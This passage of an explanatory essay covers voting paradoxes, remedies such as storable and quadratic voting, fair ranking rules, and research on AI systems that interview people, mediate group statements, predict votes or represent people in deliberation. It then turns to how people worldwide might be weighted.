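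*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses the same five voters to illustrate Anscombe's paradox, an extreme version in which the majority's choices on each issue, taken together, would lose a vote against their exact opposites.

The vote on the whole package is not obviously the better guide. The five voters hold 15 opinions between them. Choosing X throughout satisfies six of these, while choosing Y throughout satisfies nine, even though it disappoints most of the voters on most of their opinions.

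*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) studies one remedy, which is to take the packages that would pass a final vote and find the one closest to the separate majority results. Here the group needs to switch the result on only one issue. If it chooses Y on the first two issues and X on the third, voters 2 to 5 each agree with two of the three results, and the package passes 4–1. But voter 1 now loses on all three issues, and switching a different issue would have done the same to voter 2 or voter 3.

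The new package also loses 3–2 to choosing Y on every issue, because most people want Y on the third issue. Choosing Y on every issue loses 3–2 to choosing X on every issue, which in turn loses to the new package by two votes to one, with two people indifferent. The packages form the same kind of cycle as the housemates' options, even though no single issue has more than two options.

If everyone agrees on how important each issue is, there is always a package of decisions that matches the majority view on issues making up more than half of the total importance and doesn't lose a vote against the opposite package. Baharav and colleagues show that this guarantee fails when people disagree about importance. With as few as two different views of importance, every package that survives such a vote can be very far from what majorities want on the individual issues. A worldwide scheme would almost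 certainly face such disagreement.

Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the winning side averages at least 75% of the vote across the issues. The paradox requires more than half of the voters to each disagree with more than half of the results. Even if everyone else agreed with every result, average agreement would then be below ½ × ½ + ½ × 1, or 75%. In the example it is 60%. An AI combining votes could check this average with little computation and ask for a vote on the whole package only when the average is below 75%.

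The check doesn't help with issues that are logically linked. Suppose three officials agree that they should close a beach if, and only if, the water is contaminated and the contamination would make swimmers ill:

| | Is the water contaminated? | Would it make swimmers ill? | Close the beach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ivo | yes | no | no |
| Mei | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

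Each official is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for closing the beach, and a majority votes to keep it open. This is called the discursive dilemma, and it can occur even with large majorities. If a decision depends on three conditions and a different 20% of people reject each one, every condition has 80% support, but only 40% of people accept all three.

A scheme with separate domains is prone to this problem because it might give the two factual questions to experts and put the closure decision to a public vote. The officials could instead vote only on the reasons and accept the conclusion that follows, which would close the beach even though two of them oppose closing it. Or they could vote only on closure, which would keep the beach open without a shared reason. Voting on the reasons seems better when officials have to explain their decisions and treat similar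 beaches alike. With either method, logically linked questions belong in the same domain.

### Votes that ignore how much people care

Suppose 60 people disagree with 40 others on two issues. Each of the 60 values winning the first issue at 5 points and the second at 1, while each of the 40 values them at 1 and 5. If the group votes on each issue separately, the 60 win both:

60 × (5 + 1) = 360

If the 40 won the second issue instead, the total would be much higher:

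(60 × 5) + (40 × 5) = 500

Vote trading, in which each side gives up the issue it cares less about, would not solve this. The 60 already win both issues, so a trade would only reduce their benefit from 6 points each to 5. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005) make this point in *Minorities and Storable Votes* with a majority of 55 and a minority of 45 who disagree about everything. The 45 could lose on a million issues and have nothing to offer in exchange.

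Vote trading is more plausible when different people make up the majority on different issues. Even then, *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (2024) says researchers haven't settled whether trading benefits the whole group, and notes that people have a reason to lie about their preferences to seem like attractive trading partners. Casella and Macé (2021) review the research in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* and conclude that trading and selling votes are typically inefficient. They find more encouraging results when people can move their own votes from one decision to another.

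With storable votes, everyone gets a stock of votes, here two, and can spread them over the issues or save them for one. If everyone puts both votes on the issue they care about most, the 60 win the first issue 120–0 and the 40 win the second 80–0, for a total of 500.

The majority can still take both issues. If 21 of its members put both votes on the second issue and the other 39 cast one vote on each, it wins 39–0 and 81–80. This requires the majority to coordinate and to guess correctly where the minority will put its votes. Casella and colleagues think a majority that cares enough should be able to overrule the minority, so that the minority wins mainly when its own preferences are strong and the majority's are weak. In their experiments, people often cast more or fewer votes than game theory predicts. But they fairly consistently cast more when they had more at stake, which was enough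 to bring the overall results close to the predictions. Mistakes hurt the minority more than the majority, which would probably have won anyway. Storable votes are also a limited remedy for deep divisions. Casella (2005), who first proposed them, based her results on conditions that include preferences not being too polarized and the series of decisions being long enough.

Quadratic voting lets people buy votes with credits, and x votes on an issue cost x² credits. Suppose everyone has 26 credits. Each of the 60 can buy five votes on the first issue for 25 credits and one on the second for 1 credit, and each of the 40 can do the reverse. The 60 then win the first issue 300 to 40 and lose the second 200 to 60, so the total is again 500.

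The square makes people's votes match their values. Let v be the value someone places on winning, and p the increase in her chance of winning from one more vote. An extra vote is worth pv to her. When she has x votes, a little more voting power costs about 2x per vote, so she stops buying when the two are equal:

x = pv ÷ 2

If p is the same for everyone, someone who cares five times as much buys five times as many votes, so the vote total picks the same winner as the utilitarian sum. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof by Lalley and Weyl that no other pricing rule achieves this when people agree on p. *Voting Squared* (2015) proposes using quadratic voting in politics, and argues that older protections for minorities, such as supermajorities and rights enforced by judges, cause problems such as gridlock and corruption.

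In the original version, people buy votes with real money. If a euro matters a tenth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, the rich person buys ten times as many votes for the same benefit. Giving everyone equal credits removes this advantage but has the same drawback as putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who could lose her home in either vote gets the same 26 credits as someone with a mild opinion on both.

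Georgescu and colleagues consider collusion the most worrying weakness, with or without equal credits. Suppose two people have 100 credits each and care about different causes. Acting alone, each can buy 10 votes for her own cause. If both split their credits evenly between the two causes, each cause gets √50 + √50, or about 14.1 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) derives this gain of a factor of √2. The two people need only a private promise to achieve it. Fake identities are even more powerful, since one person who splits 100 credits between 100 accounts gets 100 votes instead of 10. A worldwide version would therefore need a reliable way to tell people apart, and that still wouldn't stop private deals.

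Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested both systems on four measures proposed for California's 2016 ballot, covering bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. They recruited 647 Californians online, asked them to divide 100 points among the measures by importance, and gave about half of them one bonus vote to add to their ordinary votes. The others used a simplified quadratic system in which they could cast either four ordinary votes or a smaller number of heavier ones.

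Neither system changed the result on any measure. Casella and Sanchez then drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each group's answers. On average, a minority won at least one measure in 35% of simulations with the bonus vote and 30% with the quadratic system. On a welfare scale from 0% (random decisions) to 100% (the best possible result), the bonus vote scored 85%, against 71% for majority voting in the same group. The quadratic system scored 98%, against 94% for majority voting in its group. These differences weren't statistically significant.

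When the simulations used people's actual voting choices, welfare fell in 28% of the cases where the bonus vote let a minority win, and in 36% of the cases where the quadratic system did. One reason may be that 40% of people in the quadratic group put everything into a single heavy vote, while theory recommended this for only 24%.

A test using student elections at Columbia University was more favourable. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) estimated that when the minority felt particularly strongly, a bonus vote would let it win at least one election 15–30% of the time, and that welfare would rise in 85–95% of those cases.

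These systems help by linking decisions that separate domains are meant to keep apart. If people could save votes from school budgets and cast them on a neighbour's religious freedom, they would be using power from one of Walzer's spheres in another. A scheme could reduce this risk by letting people move votes only within a domain, such as between budget decisions. That would help the minority on issues within the domain, but not with a choice between domains.

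### The same people losing every time

Storable votes help a permanent minority that gets to vote each time. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) describes perpetual voting, which instead takes account of the results of earlier votes, so that groups that have lost can expect to win eventually. But an AI may use one fixed formula for thousands of decisions without asking anyone to vote again.

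Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, ask whether a fixed formula can be fair to everyone over time. They study linear ranking rules, which rank items by a weighted sum of their features, as linear reward models do. A food charity, for example, might rank the places that could receive a donation by how near they are and how much they need it:

Score = (weight on nearness × nearness) + (weight on need × need)

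Each person has her own preferred weights, and the charity has to combine them into one set. The obvious method is to average them, but then a minority can lose every comparison. Suppose 70% of people want to favour nearby places and give nearness a weight of +1, 30% want to favour distant ones and give it −1, and nobody cares about need. The average weight on nearness is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. That is positive, so the charity ranks every place exactly as the majority wants.

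Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean. It treats each person's weights as a direction, like an arrow on a map, and chooses the direction that minimises:

Sum over groups of (group's share of the population) × (angle to that group's direction)²

In the example, the two groups point in opposite directions, 180° apart. The angular mean is 54° from the majority and 126° from the minority. If the items' features are spread evenly in all directions, a group's average agreement with the combined ranking is:

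Share of pairs ranked the same way = 1 − angle ÷ 180°

This gives 70% for the majority and 30% for the minority, in proportion to their sizes. The paper's main theorem guarantees that every group whose members have identical weights gets at least its proportional share of agreement in the long run, however many groups and features there are. The proof shows that the angular mean is at most (1 − share) × 180° from any group.

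The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Two unrelated rankings agree on about half of all pairs, so a minority of 30% could do better with a random ranking than with the 30% share it is due. In the food example, the minority gets its 30% because the charity ranks places mostly by need, which neither side cares about. The compromise direction is 54° away from the majority's, so it puts a weight of 0.59 on nearness and 0.81 on need. A weight of 0.81 on lack of need would satisfy the formula equally well.

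When the disagreement is milder, the choice of method barely matters. If 70% of people cared only about nearness and 30% only about need, averaging the weights would give 87% agreement for the first group and 63% for the second. The angular mean would give 85% and 65%.

The experiments point the same way. They used preferences from 137 people about dilemmas for self-driving cars, 404 people about kidney patients and 19 people about food donations. People's weights were similar enough that all five methods tested gave nearly identical results. To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features in each dataset that divided people most. Converting their results into percentages gives the average agreement for whoever did worst under each method:

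| Dataset, two features | Share each person is due | Averaged weights | Angular mean | Borda | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 3% | 22% |
| Kidney patients | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 19% |
| Food donations | 5% | 10% | 15% | 9% | 30% |

The angular mean gave everybody at least the share they were due, but in the first two datasets at least one person still disagreed with nearly every comparison. Proportional Sequential Borda did far better. It builds a new ranking for each batch of items by repeatedly choosing the Borda winner and then reducing the influence of the people who helped it win.

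No fixed set of weights can guarantee proportional results within every batch, although the shortfall shrinks as batches get larger. Fixed weights are still valuable because the charity can publish them and anyone can check how it will treat each applicant. But when a group would otherwise lose almost every time, the stronger protection of an adaptive method seems worth some loss of simplicity.

The theorem also assumes that features are spread evenly in all directions, which real features often aren't. The angular mean stayed proportional when the researchers tested other distributions, so this assumption is a smaller problem than the guarantee's low standard.

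### Labels that decide the outcome

Suppose an author has written a book that mocks a religion. She wants to publish it as it is, some people want it to carry a warning, and others want a ban. The first choices in her country and in the whole world are:

| | Publish as it is | Add a warning | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her country | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| The world | 20% | 25% | 55% |

Everyone who prefers one of the extremes ranks the warning second. The book could reasonably be a personal matter, because its writer is expressing her own beliefs. It could also be a national matter, because her country has to keep the peace between religious groups, or a global one, because believers everywhere can read it online. People who see free expression as a basic right might demand a high threshold for any restriction.

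| Label | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Personal matter | the author chooses | published as it is |
| National policy | majority vote in her country | a warning, which beats publishing as it is by 60–40 and a ban by 75–25 |
| Basic right | two-thirds of her country must support a restriction | published as it is, because only 60% support even a warning |
| Global matter | majority vote of the world | a ban, with 55% |

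Everyone's preferences are the same in every row. Anyone who can predict these results has a reason to argue for whichever label helps her side, whatever she thinks of the principle behind it.

A vote on the label wouldn't settle the dispute, just as the villagers couldn't settle their choice of rule by voting. The author would choose "personal", a majority of her country would choose "national", and a majority of the world would choose "global".

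Splitting the case into smaller questions can help. The author might decide what she writes, her country might decide whether schools stock the book, and each reader might decide whether a chatbot may quote it to them. But Ostrogorski's paradox has more opportunities to arise when there are more questions, and people could still disagree about which question covers an online bookshop.

A priority ordering is more predictable, because the scheme ranks the labels in advance and uses the first one that fits. The author can publish her book as it is if basic rights come first, but the world can ban it if global matters do. The labels need narrow definitions, because a broad one at the top would also cover the cases meant for those below it. For example, if any offence felt abroad made a matter global, hardly any matters would still be treated as personal.

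Appeals can correct individual mistakes. They work best when reviewers have to apply a label to a whole class of cases, such as all books that criticise any religion, including the reviewers' own. Reviewers will find it harder to misapply a label to suit one book if the same label will later apply to books they like. Someone still needs the authority to rule on appeals, and deciding who is part of the wider question of who chooses the rules.

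The scheme also needs a default for cases where the label remains in doubt. If the default were individual choice, the author could keep her book on sale by endlessly disputing the label, and if it were a ban, her opponents could use the same tactic to keep the book off the shelves. A temporary warning might be a better default during an appeal, since the book remains available and officials can remove the warning later. Some disputes have no such middle option, though, and in those the default may decide the case.

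The best available combination is probably a fixed priority ordering with narrow definitions, appeals, and a time limit on any default. This would make it harder to choose a label just to get one particular result, but people who can foresee which side an ordering will usually favour would still have reason to fight over the ordering.

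## How AI systems collect and speak for people's preferences

The three housemates could write all their preferences on one sheet of paper. A country has far more people and far more questions, and most people have never given an opinion on most of them. AI systems can help fill in this larger preference profile by interviewing people, drafting statements for them to judge, predicting their votes, or arguing on their behalf. Each of these methods leaves people less to do themselves than the one before, and gives them fewer chances to notice when a model misrepresents their preferences.

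### Interviewing people in their own words

An AI interviewer asks an open question, chooses a follow-up based on the answer, and later condenses the transcript into a summary. This can capture things that a ballot can't. For example, a villager might accept plan B only if the footpath across the field stays open, and a ranking of A, B and C would not record that condition.

*Can AI interview?* (Rogers and Carlsen, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 41 university students each had a text conversation with either an AI system or a trained but non-expert human interviewer. Both kinds of interview took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew about 65% more text from each student. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the software, attributes the difference to the AI writing each question much faster. The researchers could run the model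 on their own equipment because it was small, so interviewing large numbers of people might not require an expensive model.

The experiment measured how much the students said and how specific and relevant their answers were, but not whether the transcripts recorded their preferences accurately. Only students in the AI group skipped questions. They may have felt less pressure to answer, or taken the interview less seriously.

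*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that an AI interviewer may ask shallow follow-up questions, misunderstand answers, or leave relevant details out of its summaries. Omissions matter most when a model summarises the views of a whole population. If 990 people like a new bus and ten wheelchair users say they can't board it, a summary of the most common view leaves out the most important fact. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, cite evidence that language models reproduce frequent points well but miss rare, informative ones. They also describe an attempt to analyse public comments for an American government agency using language models, whose summaries often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways.

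Those models are now old, and human officials also make mistakes when they read thousands of submissions. But officials' biases differ and may partly cancel out, whereas a single model can repeat the same bias in every summary. Asking people to approve the summaries of their own submissions would catch some errors, but the wheelchair users still wouldn't learn from this that the final report had dropped their complaint.

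### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write statements that a divided group could jointly accept. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that agreement would emerge if rational people deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. A round took about 15 minutes:

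1. About five people each wrote a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A personalised reward model used each person's paragraph to predict how she would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose which drafts the group would see.
5. The participants ranked those drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picked the winner.
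6. They wrote criticisms of the winner, the machine drafted revised statements, and the group ranked those too.

The voting rule was the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other by majority wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method rates each chain of victories by its weakest link. In the earlier example with 23 voters, X beats Y with 12 votes, Y beats Z with 13, and Z beats X with 15. The chain from Y through Z to X has a weakest link of 13, which is stronger than X's 12-vote victory over Y, so Y ranks above X. Y also ranks above Z, because Y's 13-vote victory over Z is stronger than the chain from Z through X to Y, whose weakest link is 12. Y therefore wins.

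The Schulze method suits candidate statements written by a language model, because near-identical statements can't split the vote. Under the Borda rule, by contrast, 35 copies of plan A were enough to change the village's result. But the Schulze method still follows majorities, so it would still choose A in the village. Any compromise has to come from the model's drafting. A new plan from the model would beat A if all 49 of A's opponents and just two of its 51 supporters preferred it.

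Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each group to mediate. The mediators weren't professionals, but they had training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time, a modest lead. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

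The machine also seems to have brought people closer together. The gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue grew by about eight points on average, so groups became less evenly split. People who only read one another's opinions showed no such change. The mediation itself may be the cause, because an exploratory analysis found similar movement in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

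Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. According to an analysis of the text, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The criticism stage therefore gave minorities extra influence that the voting rule alone doesn't guarantee.

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't make consensus the goal of deliberation. A more practical problem with aiming for consensus is that people can agree on a statement because it has little content.

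*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public website where AI agents write and rank statements for their users. It compared ten ways of producing a statement, with two language models as judges. The website's own method, which uses the Schulze rule, produced the statements that best represented users' views, but they scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. Telling a model to be specific raised those scores to 3.9 and 2.9 but lowered the scores for representing users, and the judges differed on how much. In comparisons with a standard summary, one judge's score fell from 62% to 26%, while the other's fell only from 93% to 87%. The users didn't rate the statements, so the size of the trade-off is still unclear.

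*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that larger groups could make blandness worse. It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters. Residents could inspect the result at every level. However, if a bare majority of six out of ten can carry each stage, 216 well-placed residents (6 × 6 × 6) could determine the final statement. This would be very unlikely with random seating, but might not be if residents could sit with their friends.

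### Generative social choice

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that produces a short list of statements, called a slate, instead of a single statement. Each statement on the slate represents an equal share of the people.

When a slate of k statements represents n people, any group of at least n/k people is large enough to deserve a statement. The slate satisfies *balanced justified representation* if each statement can be matched to about n/k people without ignoring any such group. A group is ignored if, for some value θ, some statement would be worth at least θ to every member, but each member is matched to a statement worth less than θ to them.

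The process builds the slate one statement at a time. It looks for the statement with the highest value to its (n/k)th strongest supporter. It matches that statement to its n/k strongest supporters, sets those people aside, and repeats the search among everyone else.

Suppose the village wants four statements, chosen from A, B and C, and the same one can be chosen more than once. The first is B, which 25 people value at 9. The next two are A, which another 50 people value at 6. That leaves 14 people who prefer C, ten who prefer B and one who prefers A. The fourth statement is C, because it's worth at least 3 to each of them, while B is worth only 1 to some and A is worth nothing to most. The village ends up with A twice and B and C once each, close to the 51%, 35% and 14% who rank them first.

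The process always satisfies the definition. If a group of 25 people would all get at least θ from some statement, all 25 are still available at the start of the first round that matches any of them. The process could therefore choose a statement worth at least θ to 25 people in that round. The statement it does choose must also be worth at least θ to each of the 25 people it matches, so at least one member of the group gets at least θ.

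The proof assumes that a language model can write the best possible statement and predict everyone's values perfectly. Fish and colleagues leave it to experiments to test how well real models do this, so the guarantee becomes more useful as models improve. They also prove that, without some regular structure in people's preferences, any practical process needs prompts that grow in proportion to the number of participants. With enough structure, random samples of people are sufficient.

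In their trial, 100 US residents described their views on abortion policy, and the process turned these into five statements. A new sample of 100 people was then matched to the statements that fitted them best, with 20 people assigned to each. When they rated their statements, 84 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is good evidence that the five statements described the range of opinion. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up with the same main title, compares the task to electing a committee with statements as the candidates. A committee can then vote, but the five statements about abortion can't all become law, so choosing among them requires another rule.

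### Predicting votes that people haven't cast

In the Habermas Machine, people could correct a poor prediction by ranking the drafts themselves. Predictions matter more if they replace votes altogether.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested how well six language models could predict Brazilians' choices between pairs of policy proposals from two presidential candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. It compared the models with a simple rule that people prefer the proposals of the candidate who shares their politics. The models did better in 21 of 24 cases. When left-wing participants chose proposals from Lula's programme, every model was at least 80% accurate, compared with 71% for the simple rule. The models could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the simple rule cannot do. Current models would probably do better, because those tested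 included LLaMA-2, from 2023.

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) used Google's Gemini to recommend parties to German voters and compared its recommendations with a benchmark. The benchmark matched voters to the parties closest to their views, using experts' ratings of the parties and giving more weight to the issues each voter cared about. Gemini and the benchmark recommended the same party to just under 70% of voters. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, whereas the benchmark recommended it to 20%, and only 15% reported voting for it. If Gemini's recommendations had replaced votes, the AfD's share would have nearly doubled. However, the recommendations were advice, not predictions, and people also vote for reasons other than policy.

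High individual accuracy can hide this kind of bias. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) distinguishes accuracy about individuals from accuracy about a group's overall result. Suppose 52 people support a proposal and 48 oppose it. A model that predicts 90% of them correctly can still reverse the result if all ten of its mistakes are supporters it counts as opponents, because the predicted vote is then 42 to 58. Conversely, if 60 people support a proposal, 40 oppose it, and the model gets 20 on each side wrong, it predicts the correct total but misrepresents 40 people.

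The paper's method can ask a model about each voter several times and take the most common answer. This reduces random errors, but a consistent bias will usually appear in every repetition. Tessler and colleagues point out that models may be less accurate for people who don't naturally write in standard English. They suggest showing people the predictions so that they can correct them, and asking more questions when a model is unsure. That's practical for a single group discussion, but if a system made thousands of predictions for each person, correcting them and answering questions would soon take more attention than the voting it was meant to replace.

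### AI representatives that deliberate

An AI representative takes part in a discussion as well as predicting a vote. It responds to objections and may offer concessions. On Habermolt, an agent interviews its user and keeps a written record of her views. It can then join discussions in her absence, write an opinion for her and rank the available statements. She can edit or withdraw anything her agent submits, and a weekly email points out one thing worth checking.

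Low and colleagues found that agents' opinions were more alike when written without a new interview on the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview, though there were only 33 of those. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents' opinions began with the same words. Longer memories didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The models may have been filling gaps in their knowledge of users with their own default views. Only eight of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site had ever revised one.

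In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of AI representatives, which they call pluralistic agents. In early trials with simulated people, the agents discussed rules for groups of AI systems and agreed at the first opportunity in all 1,000 discussions. The researchers wanted longer disagreements, so they had the agents divide a budget between four priorities instead. On privacy, for example, more money for limiting government surveillance meant less for the other three priorities.

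They then recruited Americans online, and 746 people passed an attention check. Each tried three processes in random order:

| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | argued her own case with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | gave an interview, then let an agent argue for her | 6.9 |
| Single AI | gave an interview, then let one model write the budget | 6.1 |

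The researchers report that pluralistic agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from the questionnaire after each process, where pluralistic agents scored 0.26 standardised units above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. The share was 58% when people compared all three processes at the end (effects of 0.33 and 0.57), and 40% in ratings made during the discussions. The fairness result is stronger because pluralistic agents and direct discussion didn't differ significantly in perceived fairness.

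These figures also don't compare AI representatives with ordinary democracy. Even in the direct discussion, the participant was the only human, and the other four speakers were AI agents imitating invented people. When asked to imagine a discussion with other humans instead, participants split 50–50 on whether they would prefer it to having an agent.

The researchers measured influence separately, in 5,947 discussions between agents for simulated people. They compared the budget that each person wanted with the group's final budget:

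Similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If someone wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group split it 25/25/25/25, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the similarity would be 80.

Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Stating exact numbers also helped, more so when they didn't exaggerate. Agents that spoke later or were based on Claude Opus 5 also had an advantage, while those based on Mistral Large did worse than the rest. With nearly 30,000 agents, even small advantages could be statistically significant. But an election wouldn't normally give people more influence for using a better tool to express their preferences.

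This can happen because the process has no explicit aggregation rule. Another model, the Policy Writer, drafts a budget after each round and revises it in response to the discussion, so how much each argument counts depends on that model. If the software averaged everyone's preferred budget instead, long messages would have no effect unless they changed someone's mind, though people would have more reason to exaggerate. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but haven't tested this. They also found that people with less cooperative agents were more likely to favour pluralistic agents over direct discussion, so developers who try to satisfy each user may make the agents less cooperative.

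### Lazar and Manuali's objection

Lazar and Manuali argue that tools like these may do little for democracy where power is unequal and people disagree deeply. Democratic procedures let people with conflicting interests live together partly because the losers can see how they lost. Anybody can understand a majority vote and check the count. If a language model writes the outcome, a loser can't see how the model weighed her view, another run might give a different answer, and someone may have manipulated the model with hidden instructions.

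They also doubt that the experiments tell us much about real politics. Participants resembled a jury, calmly discussing questions that mostly didn't affect them directly. If a decision could cost people their jobs or land, they would read a statement more suspiciously, and organised groups would try to influence the model. Finally, some of democracy's value comes from taking part. People develop civic virtues by doing politics themselves, and meeting opponents may change their minds, which can't happen if their agents meet instead.

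The later results on pluralistic agents partly support this objection. If people can gain influence by using a better model or a cleverly worded instruction, those with more money or technical skill will probably gain more of it. That would turn existing inequality into political inequality, even if everyone had exactly one agent.

The Habermas Machine's developers come closest to replying in the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues. They say the machine should produce proposals for people to criticise, approve or reject, not binding policy. Its voting rule is explicit, and developers could replace it with one that gives minorities more weight. People could also inspect and correct the model's predictions. Tessler and colleagues accept that nobody knows whether participants would act in good faith when the political stakes are real. Anthis and colleagues similarly recommend using agents to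 extend human participation rather than replace it, especially in technical discussions that most people could never join.

The reply works better for some systems than for others. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people ranked the final candidate statements themselves, so someone whose choice lost could check the count even if she couldn't see how the model wrote the drafts. A budget from the Policy Writer has no such count to check. Group members' views in the Habermas Machine experiments also moved closer together without the members meeting, which is some evidence that personal contact isn't necessary for agreement to grow. And being able to correct an agent protects people little if, as on Habermolt, more than 90% of users never do it.

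Lazar and Manuali still think the experiment with AI representatives is worth running, because politicians often represent people badly too. They see a role for language models in informal public debate, and possibly in summarising consultations if the summaries become reliable. They also say that equality and authorisation matter much more when a state uses force than when a developer decides how a chatbot should talk, so on their view the same tool could be acceptable in one domain but not in another.

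### What people agree to, and what a prediction can authorise

Consent to an interview doesn't cover everything a system might do with the answers. The students in the interview experiment gave informed consent and knew whether a human or an AI was interviewing them, which was enough for a study. But a Habermolt agent can join new discussions at regular intervals, and its user may not know about most of them. Someone who described her views on parks might not expect her agent to use them to form an opinion on housing. Her consent would mean little unless she knew which domains her agent covers, how long it can act, and how to stop it before a decision takes effect.

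The process can also change the preferences it is supposed to record. In a virtual citizens' assembly that used the Habermas Machine, support for making it easier to enter the UK as an asylum seeker rose from 39% before the discussions to 51% afterwards. That shift would have changed the result of a majority vote from rejection to narrow approval. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements caused such shifts, but that doesn't rule out every kind of influence.

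In the study of pluralistic agents, people's own budgets changed by an average of 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 points when they spoke for themselves. Neither figure isolates the effect of the interview, and some of the change may be noise, since few people would divide 100 points the same way twice. A change of mind can be an improvement if someone has learned something, but an interviewer that talks to everybody could push a whole population slightly in one direction. Developers could record people's preferences before and after the interview, and treat a decision as unsettled if it depends on which set of preferences they use.

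Even a perfect prediction of someone's choice doesn't give anyone permission to act on it. Suppose Ines knows that Omar would agree to a fourth tenant. She still has to ask him, because the house's unanimity rule gives him the right to refuse, and he hasn't yet decided whether to use it. Yudkowsky's proposal has this problem in an extreme form, since its AI might act on the predicted wishes of people it had never asked.

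Omar could authorise Ines in advance to answer for him, as shareholders do when they appoint a proxy. Her authority would then come from the appointment, and he could withdraw it even if all her predictions were right. An AI representative could be authorised in the same way. That might be enough for a routine vote if people receive notice and can overrule their agents. It seems much too weak for giving up a basic right or making an irreversible choice, where a high threshold partly protects each person's own decision. Predictions are safer to use for choosing which of 500 proposals to put on a ballot, because people can still vote against every proposal on it.

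## Who is counted worldwide, and what trials with the public have done

Every method of collecting preferences, from a paper ballot to an AI representative, requires deciding who has standing, which is the first of Baum's three decisions, and how much each of those people counts. Either choice can determine the result before anyone states a preference.

### Four ways to weight people

Suppose three countries with 100 million people between them share a lake and are considering a ban on industrial fishing:

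| | Population | Support for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 80 million | 55% |
| Country 2 | 12 million | 40% |
| Country 3 | 8 million | 40% |

They could weight their people in at least four ways:

- One person, one vote: 52 million people support the ban and 48 million oppose it, so it passes.
- One state, one vote: most people in two of the three countries oppose the ban, so it fails.
- Weight by stake: people with more to gain or lose count for more. If two million people live off industrial fishing and 90% of them oppose the ban, it fails once each of them counts for more than 3.5 other people.
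- Equal weight for cultures: every cultural community has the same total weight, whatever its size. If the region has communities of 70, 20 and 10 million people, and support for the ban is 54%, 40% and 62%, the average is 52% and the ban passes.

Weighting by stake would maximise total benefit here, as in the village's choice between A and B. But people who drink from the lake or eat its fish also have a stake, so somebody would have to compare very different kinds of stake.

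Giving each culture equal weight keeps a small culture's views from being lost in a large one's average, but it requires an official list of cultures. If the list counts the community of 20 million as two communities because it speaks two dialects, average support falls to 49% and the ban fails. Near-duplicate answers caused the same problem in training language models.

Counting states instead of people gives far more weight to people in less populous countries. Each of the 193 members of the United Nations has one vote in the General Assembly. According to the UN's 2024 projections, the world had about 8.2 billion people in 2025, of whom roughly 1.46 billion lived in India and fewer than 10,000 in Tuvalu. A Tuvaluan therefore has about 150,000 times the weight of an Indian. The 97 least populous members hold a majority of the votes but have under 4% of the world's people. Just over half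 of all people live in the seven most populous countries, which together have under 4% of the votes.

Counting states also gives the vote to governments, which may not represent their own citizens. Counting people can leave small countries out. A sample of 1,000 people that matched the world's population would include about 178 Indians, 172 Chinese and 42 Americans, while around 90 countries would each have less than one participant on average.

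### Children, future people and people offline

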